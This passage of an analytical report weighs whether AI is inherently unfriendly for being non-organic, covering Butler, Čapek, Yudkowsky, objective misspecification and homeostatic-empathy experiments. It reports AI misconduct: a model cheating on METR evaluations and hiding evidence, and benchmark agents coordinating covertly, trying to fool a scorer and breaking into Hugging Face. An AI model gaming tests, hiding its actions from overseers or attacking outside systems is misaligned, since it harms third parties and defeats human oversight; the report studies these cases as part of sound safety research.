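# Whether AI is inherently unfriendly to humans because it is not organic

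## What the claim says and what it would take to show it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of machines that do work people otherwise do with their minds, such as answering questions, writing programs and steering vehicles. Since the nineteenth century, people have worried that such machines might harm the humans who built them. Every mind anyone had met before computers was made of living cells, while AI systems run on silicon chips. Some people believe this difference alone determines how AI will eventually treat humans.

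The claim is that any artificial mind, because it is not organic, will eventually carry out human instructions in ways that harm humans.

In this report, the substrate of a mind is the physical material and machinery it runs on, such as living neurons or silicon chips. A substrate is organic if it consists of living, carbon-based cells that maintain themselves by metabolism. Design means everything about a mind other than its material: its architecture, its objective, its training data and method, and the setting where people use it. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the humans concerned intend or value. A mind is unfriendly if it tends to harm humans, for whatever reason.

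### The claim as an argument

Set out as premises, the claim looks like this:

1. Artificial minds are not organic.
2. Not being organic gives a mind some property, X.
3. X makes a mind carry out human instructions in ways that harm humans.
4. This happens to every artificial mind at some time.

Few people would dispute premise 1 as a description of current AI systems, but it is not true by definition, because someone might one day grow an artificial mind from living cells.

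Most of the difficulty lies in explaining why having no living cells would lead a machine to do harm. A pocket calculator has no living cells, and it is harmless. A defender of the claim therefore has to name the property that would cause harm, and people have offered at least four candidates. Machines may act on what someone literally asked for when the person meant something else. They may lack feelings, and with them any concern for others. Their hardware may need physical conditions that organic life cannot survive. Or small failures may accumulate over the years until one of them is disastrous. Later sections examine each candidate.

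To support the claim, a trait that makes AI unfriendly to humans has to pass two tests. First, every non-organic mind must have the trait, and must have it because it is non-organic. A trait that machines have only because of how engineers currently train them fails this test, since it comes from their design and engineers could in principle train it away. Second, organic minds must lack the trait, or at least have much less of it. If any mind with enough power, human or artificial, ends up hurting those with less, then AI would be dangerous, but the claim would be wrong about the reason, and building AI out of neurons would not make it safer.

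### Three things "hostile" can mean

People who call AI hostile may mean that it is malicious. An employee who loses his job and then deletes the company's files acts from malice, because he wants to harm the company.

They may instead mean indifference. A lorry driver who leaves his engine running all night under a bedroom window has nothing against the person trying to sleep upstairs. He just wants a warm cab. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a city's traffic and starts driving over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It does this because nothing in its design marks running people over as bad, not because it is fanatical about traffic.

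People who call AI inherently unfriendly may instead mean that its needs conflict with ours. If two farms share a stream and each needs more than half of the water in a dry summer, at least one farm's crop will die, even if the farmers are friends.

"Unfriendly", as defined above, covers malice, indifference and conflicting needs, and an argument that rules out one often doesn't address the others. Proving that machines cannot feel resentment would rule out malice but not indifference. A machine that cared about people would not be indifferent to them, but it could still compete with them for scarce resources such as water. Much of the confusion in popular debate comes from people mixing up the three, usually by hearing an argument about indifference or needs and picturing malice.

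### "Always" and "eventually"

The claim contains two quantifiers, words that fix how many cases a statement covers. "Always" ranges over minds and "eventually" ranges over times. Write H(m, t) for "mind m seriously harms humans at time t while carrying out their instructions". The claim is then

∀m ∃t H(m, t),

or in words: for every artificial mind there is some time at which it does harm. To deny it is to assert

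∃m ∀t ¬H(m, t),

that is, that there is at least one artificial mind which never does harm at any time.

The word "inherently" implies that unfriendliness comes with the material, so the claim covers every artificial mind that anyone could build. A critic could therefore refute it by showing that one permanently harmless artificial mind is possible, without having to build it.

The claim is almost impossible to disprove. If an AI system works for ten years without hurting anyone, a defender of the claim can reply that the harm will come in the eleventh year, and no finite record of good behaviour can rule that out. Records of bad behaviour do not prove the claim either, because even after a thousand harmful systems, the next one might be harmless.

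Suppose an AI system harms nobody for a year, and its owners then destroy it. Read literally, that one case would refute the claim. A defender will surely reply that the claim only covers minds that keep running, which seems fair. But the claim is then about what a mind would do if people left it on indefinitely, which nobody can observe. Observation alone therefore cannot decide the question, and a defender needs an argument that X produces harm given enough time. Experiments can still help to show whether a proposed X comes from the material or from the training.

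The size of the harm matters too. A human surgeon who operates for long enough will injure a patient, and a human who drives for long enough will probably hit someone. If any injury counts, "eventually harmful" is true of nearly every agent that does anything risky, organic or not, and the claim is no longer about AI in particular. The claim is interesting only if it concerns harm of a kind or scale that competent, well-meaning humans do not cause.

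Another common mistake is to treat the lack of a guarantee that AI will behave well as a guarantee that it will behave badly. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (*The New Atlantis*), the journal's editors Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman imagine a robot babysitter whose charge asks for a bowl of ice cream. To be certain of doing right by the child, the robot would have to settle open questions in nutrition, child psychology and parenting. Keiper and Schulman conclude that nobody could guarantee ethical behaviour in a robot without first solving all of ethics. If they are right, artificial minds come with no guarantee of good behaviour, but neither do human babysitters, who have not solved ethics either. The claim that AI is inherently unfriendly requires a guarantee of bad behaviour, which this argument does not provide.

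### The weaker claim

Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, accept a similar-sounding but weaker claim, that advanced AI will be unfriendly unless its makers design it carefully. On this view, friendly artificial minds are possible but make up only a small share of possible designs, so careless builders will fail to produce one. If AI is inherently unfriendly because it is not organic, then no design could make it friendly.

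If careful design turns out to be extremely hard, or if companies in a hurry skip it, the result could be as bad under the weaker claim as under the stronger one. Still, the two claims lead to different advice, because the weaker one gives people a reason to work on design and the stronger one gives them a reason to stop building.

In 2001 Yudkowsky held the weaker claim and was fairly optimistic. He expected even an all-out AI project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on making its system friendly as on everything else. He has since become far more pessimistic about the odds because he thinks the problem is very hard, which is different from thinking it impossible.

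### Where the idea comes from

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that humans were creating their own successors. He wrote that it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the world.

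Butler's prediction, like the modern claim, is about what will eventually happen, but he predicted that machines would become supreme, not that they would harm humans. His future machines have no jealousy, avarice or ambition. They keep humans roughly as humans keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler thought this dependence would last until machines acquired reproductive organs, which he considered a remote prospect. He ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, because he believed humans were becoming slaves, even if they were comfortable.

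It is unclear how seriously Butler meant any of this. He later expanded the idea into a chapter of his novel *Erewhon*. When some critics took the chapter as mockery of Darwin's theory, Butler wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872. He called the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it for fun, to show how plausible a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition. The argument could still be good even if he meant it as a joke. But citing Butler as an early prophet of hostile machines overlooks that he disowned the prophecy and that the machines in his original letter were not hostile.

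The hostility in this claim comes from fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), first published in Czech in 1920, introduced the word "robot" and the best-known robot revolt, in which the robots kill every human being except one. The robots are made in a factory from artificial living matter, though many people who have heard of the play probably picture metal men. Old Rossum, who discovered this substance, found that it behaved exactly like natural living matter despite its different chemistry. Young Rossum, an engineer, then simplified the human body by leaving out whatever a worker could do without, such as the capacity to feel happy or the wish to play the piano.

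Rossum's substance is not true protoplasm, so a defender of the claim could correctly say that his robots are not strictly organic. But the revolt starts because some of them are made more human. The heroine, Helena, wishes the robots were more like people, and the factory's head of physiology secretly changes the formula to oblige her. He changes only a few hundred robots, and the ringleaders come from that group. A play is not evidence about real machines, but this one is a poor illustration of the idea that inorganic matter makes machines rebel, since its robots are alive in a sense and the more human ones lead the revolt.

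Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He specified that the term describes outward behaviour and implies no particular inner workings, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. He also asked that such a system be able to move itself onto different and error-prone hardware without becoming less friendly, which makes sense only if friendliness belongs to the design.

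In the same work, Yudkowsky argued at length against the idea that AIs will rebel as humans do. He argued that resentment of a master evolved in humans, whose ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where tribal politics decided who ate and who mated. Evolution equipped them to detect exploitation, hate it and try to overthrow the chief. Such intricate machinery, in his view, does not appear in a computer program by accident. He asked readers to imagine punching a young AI in the nose. A human would hit back at once. To retaliate, the AI would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker meant to damage it, and that hitting back might change how other people behave in future. It would more likely just decide to stand somewhere else next time. The short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* also treats the idea that hostility does not automatically "pop up" in an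 AI as basic to this whole approach.

Yudkowsky still thought AI could be dangerous. He complained that Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things, and the traffic controller in his example kills pedestrians without resenting them. His argument also depends on how the AI is built. He granted that artificial evolution, in which programs compete and the winners multiply, would make friendliness harder to achieve, but he doubted that it would reproduce human instincts unless someone recreated the pressures that had shaped them.

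### Who defends the claim today

It is hard to find a scholar who defends the bare claim. It seems to appear mostly in films, conversation and online comment, though this is an impression rather than a count.

Keiper and Schulman come close in one respect, because they tie a mind's attitude to its being alive. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, because only they must constantly renew themselves through metabolism, and that needs turn objects in the world into goals. From this they conclude in their New Atlantis essay that a being without longings very similar to human ones "cannot be our friend". But a being that is not our friend need not be our enemy, since most of the people we deal with in a day are not our friends and few of them harm us.

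The closest thing to a systematic defence of the claim comes from the philosopher Forrest Landry and from Remmelt Ellen, who has argued Landry's case in online debate with AI safety researchers. Landry's thesis, called substrate-needs convergence, is based on the physical needs of machinery. According to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of his work, any attempt to use artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work) will eventually end all carbon-based life on the planet. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction to the thesis, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

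Even so, Landry's thesis differs from the claim set out above. The introduction restricts it to AI systems comprehensive enough to form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems that persist over time. This excludes a chatbot that depends on human engineers for its electricity and chips, so Landry could be entirely right without "always" being true of every artificial mind. The bare claim also attributes the harm to a machine carrying out an order, whereas Landry attributes it to the machines' needs, whatever anyone has ordered. Butler's reassurance doesn't apply to his argument, which concerns machines that no longer need people to make more machines.

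## How an instruction can be carried out harmfully

Stories about wishes that come true too literally are older than computers. In W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from his son's factory then brings him that sum as compensation for the son's death in the machinery. The mathematician Norbert Wiener retold the story as a warning about automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that if people use machines that act too fast for anyone to stop them in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

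Anyone who holds that AI is inherently unfriendly can point to the same danger, that machines act on people's instructions even though people rarely ask for exactly what they want.

### From a wish to a harm

In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it bankrupts him by making an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

The owner wants a profitable business, but he can't write that goal into the control system, so he uses something the system can count, such as bottles per day. The system then runs every line around the clock, because that yields the most bottles. While customers are buying, this makes the owner richer, and he has no reason to look closely. When they stop buying, the system keeps producing, because its objective contains nothing about customers. The owner finds out six months after he should have halted production.

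Misspecification is the gap between the objective people give a system and the one they mean. It does serious damage only when the system is good at raising its score and the owner cannot step in soon enough. If the control system were weak and made only a few more bottles than before, the owner would lose a little money and correct it. Wiener worried a great deal about the owner's ability to step in. He noted that checkers programs, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had programmed them, and he warned that people might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of a war. If it had trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory, it might win by those rules while losing the country.

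The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his food turned to gold too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system satisfies its goal as written but violates its makers' intentions. In one of his examples, the goal is to make people smile, and the machine paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

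Developers of modern AI systems often use reinforcement learning instead of writing down a goal. A program scores what the system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score, or reward, has the same role as the bottle count. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developers meant to reward. For example, if they reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model can earn the reward by writing a good program or one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

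Adding a safeguard to an instruction helps, but the safeguard can also cause harm. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which steers events towards whatever future its user specifies. It has a button for users to press if they regret a wish, and its settings treat any future in which someone presses the button as extremely bad. When a user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and kills him before he can press it, which fully meets the device's specification.

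Lawyers and economists have long known that people cannot write complete instructions for one another either. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that a developer gives an AI system with a contract between two people. Some contracts fail because they are badly drafted, while others leave things out because enforcing every term would cost too much or because the parties expect a better-informed judge to fill the gaps later. The paper concludes that a perfect reward is routinely out of reach, and that researchers should design systems on the assumption that some divergence between the reward and what the developer wants will remain.

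### A theorem about what the instruction leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out how much damage an incomplete instruction can do. In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and is always better off with more of each. She can change the world only through a robot, and she can describe only J of the attributes to it, where J is smaller than L.

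The result depends on a few assumptions. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are possible, and raising any attribute uses some of those resources. Every attribute has a minimum value. The robot's objective rises whenever one of the mentioned attributes rises, and does not depend on the others. The robot improves its score step by step until it reaches the highest score available.

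Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its floor. In symbols, if the state s converges to s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k,

where bₖ is the floor of attribute k. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the robot stopped while some omitted attribute was still above its floor. It could then lower that attribute slightly and spend the resources this freed on a mentioned attribute. Its score would rise, so it had not reached its best score after all.

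Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not be a bad one, depending on how low the floors are. Their second theorem gives the condition for disaster. For any level of welfare u, however low, the robot will eventually push the person down to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to her is compact. Loosely, compactness means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.

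To illustrate the first theorem, suppose a person's welfare is √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of two attributes she values, and her budget limits a + b to 100. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a or b adds less to her welfare than the one before. She mentions only a in her instruction.

| Stage | a | b | Unspent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 80 | 6.3 |
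| The system spends the surplus on a | 90 | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| The system takes b's share as well | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

While the surplus lasts, the incomplete instruction doubles her welfare, and someone who watched only this stage would call it a success. Once the surplus runs out, the system can get more a only by taking it from b. The last 10 units raise the system's score by a ninth and cut her welfare by about a fifth.

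She still ends up better off than she started, because b cannot fall below zero and losing all of it lowers her welfare by only about 3 units. The example therefore illustrates the first theorem but not the second. Suppose instead that b is something like drinking water, and that her welfare is ln a + ln b, which falls without limit as b approaches zero. Her welfare then starts at 4.6. Cutting b to 0.01 lowers it to about 0, and cutting b to 0.0001 lowers it to about −4.6.

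Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the model, total welfare rises, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually drops below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

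They also prove that, with added assumptions about smoothness and diminishing returns, changes to the set-up can prevent the loss. One change is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a gain for the person, and in the example the system would stop at 90 and 10. But such a robot is hard to build, because it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has told it about.

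The person can also revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals, but this is not enough by itself. A wasteful robot might wreck something she values for a tiny gain in its score before she can react, and with the worst possible robot, her best move is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks, she can guarantee improvement by naming the attributes she currently cares about most. She can do better by combining regular revision with a robot that leaves omitted attributes alone, which leads to the best state her resources allow. In the example, she could have the robot spend 40 units on a without changing b, and then spend the other 40 on b without changing a. That leaves 50 of each and the highest possible welfare, 14.1.

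*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among several proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. The worked example shows why that might help, because a system that stopped before its last step would have left the person at her 12.6.

An objective can also go wrong without leaving anything out. The central example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is an agent that can stay at a useful intermediate stage or go on to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a very large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function gives even a small reward for the intermediate stage, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there and never pursuing the goal. Similarly, a charity that paid its staff a bonus for raising money could gradually come to do nothing else.

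### People fail in the same way

Neither the theorem nor the example depends on what the agent is made of. The "robot" could be a computer, a company or a hired gardener, as long as resources are limited, the objective leaves something out, and the agent keeps optimizing.

Teaching to the test is a familiar human case. Suppose a government funds schools according to their pupils' scores in reading and maths. A head teacher first fills idle hours with extra practice, and her pupils may well benefit. When the idle hours run out, she can raise scores further only by taking time from music, history and sport. She faces this pressure even though she is made of living cells, may love music, and knows that the government wanted educated children. Management scholars have studied such cases for decades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping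 for B*.

A trait supports the claim only if organic minds lack it or have much less of it. Humans also carry out instructions harmfully, so a defender has to argue that they have much less of this tendency. That argument has some merit, because a human employee who receives a sloppy instruction usually fills the gaps with common sense and a wish not to do anything appalling. Wiener expected bad results wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose and communicate it incompletely. If machines were always too foreign to grasp what people mean, they could differ enough from a human employee to save the claim.

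### Would an intelligent machine see the mistake?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks a brilliant machine with no common sense is a contradiction. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The paper collects several scenarios of this kind. In one, from Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a machine with the goal of making people happy rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser calls a machine with the same plan superintelligent.

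In a more careful argument, Loosemore also says that any highly intelligent machine would know its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are fuzzy, its information goes out of date, and it has to cut calculations short when resources run out. If its programmers told it that the drip plan resulted from a design error, it ought to take them seriously. To dismiss them, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that no coherent machine could know it is fallible and act as though it were not, so even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

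In his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger agreed that a superintelligent machine could work out what its makers meant. But he argued that understanding their intention would not by itself motivate the machine to follow it. Its makers would have to succeed in building in that motivation. Similarly, a good tax adviser knows what parliament intended by a rule and uses that knowledge to find the loophole. Bensinger's title can mislead, because the genie does care about something. It pursues the objective its makers actually gave it, even where that differs from what they meant.

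Bensinger's argument is stronger, because Loosemore conflates two kinds of error. The nanny could be wrong about a fact, such as whether a drip produces the most pleasure, and a machine that knows it is fallible should accept correction about that. But when the programmers say "this isn't what we wanted", they point out a mistake in the machine's reasoning only if its goal was to do what they wanted. If its goal was to maximise pleasure, they have only told it about their own wishes.

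Programmers could make "do what we want" the goal. Yudkowsky, in passages that Loosemore quotes, thought it an extremely good idea for an AI to check its goals with its programmers, but warned that they can get this instruction wrong too. A machine that maximises its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore found it odd that a machine required to ask before acting would rewire them without asking first. Whether it would do so depends on how the programmers write the check. A rule such as "do nothing until we approve" forbids the rewiring, but a target such as "make us approve as much as possible" gives the machine a reason to do it.

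Loosemore makes another argument, which Bensinger's reply does not address. He thought that the frightening scenarios all assume a machine that reasons in explicit logical statements and maximises one stated goal. He proposed instead a machine in which a great many small parts reach a decision together by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly written line could determine the outcome. He compared this design to neural networks and remarked that about seven billion such systems already existed, meaning people. Although his examples were organic, he was recommending the design to people who build machines, so he cannot have thought that it needs living cells. Bensinger's argument does not depend on the machine's material either, because he thinks everything depends on which goals the makers manage to build in.

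### What language models have changed

Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, can hold a sensible conversation about what people want, which no machine could do when Bensinger and Loosemore were writing. If someone asks one how to cheer up an elderly aunt, it will suggest a visit or a photograph album, and it can explain why she would object to a dopamine drip. It is therefore no longer realistic to picture advanced AI as too literal to understand what people mean.

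People draw opposite lessons from this. Optimists point out that language models understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended, which many people once expected to be very hard. They add that Bensinger's argument assumes programmers write the goal by hand, which nobody does for a language model. Pessimists reply that they always expected machines to understand human values and doubted only that machines would care about them. Good behaviour in ordinary conversation can't settle the disagreement, because a model that cares about human values would behave the same way there as one that has merely learned what earns approval.

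Reward hacking is more informative, because it happens when a model can score well without doing what was intended. METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, monitored the text that models write while working through a problem. METR (2025) found that the models are aware that their cheating is not what users intended "and cheat anyway". Loosemore predicted that a machine clever enough to see such an error would correct it, but these models did not. Bensinger's distinction fits them much better, although they are hardly genies, since a genie always maximises one goal and these models cheat on some tasks and do others honestly.

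### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not properly measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it got hold of hidden material that contained the expected answer.

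METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because hardly any evidence from the longest tasks remains. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

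Unlike a genie, which follows its instructions to the letter, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke them to get a result that might pass as a success. The most likely explanation is that its training rewarded results that an automatic scorer accepted, even if the model broke its instructions to get them, but METR tested the finished model and did not study how it came to cheat. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. That would be strange if models cheated because they run on silicon, since rewording a prompt does not change the chips. The other models METR tested also run on silicon, and they cheated less.

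METR noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still took some comfort in the fact that most of the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. It would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. A later section describes experiments in which reward hacking led to worse conduct.

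### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents trying to pass a test harmed a company that had nothing to do with it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into a target program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

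Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included weaknesses that nobody could exploit. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work. But they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and reject answers from cheats, so they started looking for ways to fool it.

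The attack grew out of that search. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the scorer to run the check the agents feared, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) listed some less common reasons agents gave for joining the attack, including the chance to obtain login credentials and shared infrastructure. These are useful for almost any goal, and a later section discusses why agents with very different goals might all seek them.

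The agents' chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they were trying to fool the scorer. Their behaviour looks closer to indifference than to malice towards Hugging Face, because they knew of a reason not to attack and gave it too little weight.

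The investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which is the information most needed to judge whether different training would have prevented it.

In an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key. The comparison is apt, and it shows that organic beings can misbehave in a similar way. But the agents were much more uniform than a group of students would be. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Among 533 students, many more would probably refuse, and somebody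 would probably tell a teacher. Most of the agents were copies of a single model, so they shared its faults. Brains can't be copied this way, so a defender of the claim can fairly say that a flaw in a digital mind may spread further than the same flaw in a person. But copying spreads good traits as well as flaws, and if the original model had reliably refused to join, its copies would probably have refused too.

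## Whether a mind without a body or feelings must lack concern for humans

People wince when they see someone shut a finger in a car door, because seeing the injury is unpleasant even though they aren't hurt themselves. Some neuroscientists think this shared discomfort strongly discourages people from hurting one another, and that computer programs lack it because they have no bodies to hurt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this view fairly well, since knowing that the attack was unethical hardly slowed them down.

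Someone who believes AI is inherently unfriendly can argue that machines have no feelings because they are not alive, and that this lack of feelings makes them harm people.

### From staying alive to caring about others

The argument has six steps:

1. A living body falls apart unless it keeps its internal conditions within certain limits.
2. In animals with minds, this regulation gives rise to feelings such as hunger and pain.
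3. An animal that feels its own vulnerability can share the distress of others.
4. Sharing their distress restrains it from harming them.
5. Machines have no living body to maintain, so they have no such feelings.
6. Therefore nothing restrains machines from harming people.

Homeostasis, the regulation described in step 1, keeps a living body's internal conditions within the range it needs to survive. A human body, for example, holds its temperature near 37°C by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold. People don't notice most of this regulation. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) mentions the need to breathe, which is normally unconscious but can become conscious. On this account, an animal feels a need when it is unsure of meeting it and has to act deliberately.

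The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has done much to develop step 2. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) describe feelings as a mental expression of the state of life in the body. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a Science News report on their work, describes feelings more simply as signals that something needs repair.

Steps 3 and 4 concern empathy, which comes in two kinds. Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else feels, and affective empathy is having one's own feelings change in response. A con artist needs cognitive empathy to know how lonely his victim is, but feeling upset by her loneliness would make it harder for him to exploit her.

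Language models are good at describing what people feel, so they have something like cognitive empathy. It is much harder to say whether they have anything like affective empathy. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of research on empathy in robots, compares a low battery to hunger and raises the question of what distinguishes a robot that has a low battery from one that feels bad about it. There is no agreed test for this. But the claim that AI is unfriendly is about what machines do to people, and researchers can study whether one agent's need changes another's behavior without knowing whether either feels anything.

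### An experiment with two hungry agents

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) did this with a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. In the simplest version, each of two agents is either fed or hungry. A fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step, and stays hungry until it eats. Only one agent, the possessor, has food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can only wait. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

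The possessor learns by trial and error to reduce a quantity called its drive, which measures how far it is from the state it needs to be in:

D = −ln P*(s),

where P*(s) says how desirable state s is. Yoshida and Man set P* to 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry, so the drive is about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.0 for a hungry one. To give the possessor something like affective empathy, they added half of the partner's drive to its own:

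D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

Suppose the possessor is fed and its partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it will certainly be fed at the next step, but its partner will still be hungry. If it passes the food, its partner will be fed, but the possessor has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry. The expected drive at the next step is then:

| What counts towards the possessor's drive | If it eats | If it passes the food |
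|---|---|---|
| Only its own state | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own state and half of its partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

An agent that regulates only itself should therefore keep the food, and one whose drive includes its partner's should give it away.

When Yoshida and Man trained the possessor to regulate only its own energy, it rarely passed food. It still didn't help when it could see that its partner was hungry. It helped only when its partner's hunger raised its own drive. With this coupling but no view of its partner's state, it passed food very often, whether or not its partner needed it. If it could also see its partner's state, it was more likely to pass food when its partner was hungry.

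In a harder version, the possessor had to carry food across a small grid and could judge its partner's hunger only from outward expressions. It learned to read these from how its own internal states produced its expressions. Runs averaged about 350 steps when the possessor only knew about its partner's need and about 2,150 when its drive included that need. When it had both the knowledge and the drive, runs lasted 2,600 to 2,800 steps.

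Unsurprisingly, the coupled agents helped, because Yoshida and Man had written the partner's hunger into the quantity the possessor was learning to reduce. Without this coupling, having a simulated body that could starve was not enough to produce concern, even in runs where the possessor could observe that its partner was starving. Step 3 of the argument therefore needs something extra to connect one agent's needs to another's.

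That connection doesn't require the helper to have needs of its own. If the possessor never needed food and its drive consisted only of its partner's hunger, it would have no reason to keep anything for itself. So step 6 does not follow from step 5, since a machine without a vulnerable body could still have an objective that includes people's welfare. All the agents were also software, so at least this simple kind of helping does not require living cells.

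The simulated agents probably felt nothing and so did not care about each other, as a defender could reply. But the partner still got its food, and a machine that reliably helps a person is not, in practice, unfriendly to that person.

The defender's better reply is that the possessor could read its partner's expressions because both agents produced them in the same way. Humans share a physiology with one another but not with a robot, which can learn little about a human headache from its own overheating motor. This could make it harder for a machine to recognise suffering. Language models seem to have overcome much of this difficulty by learning from human writing, although they have nothing to read when someone suffers in silence.

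Coupling also has a limit that would matter a great deal outside a simulation. The possessor's drive included only one partner, so the possessor would have had no reason to feed a third agent starving nearby, just as the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no reason to protect anything its objective leaves out. Affective empathy in people is also selective. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people feel far more for those who are close to them or resemble them, and that sympathy for a victim can make them crueller to whoever they blame.

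### Building in the missing feelings

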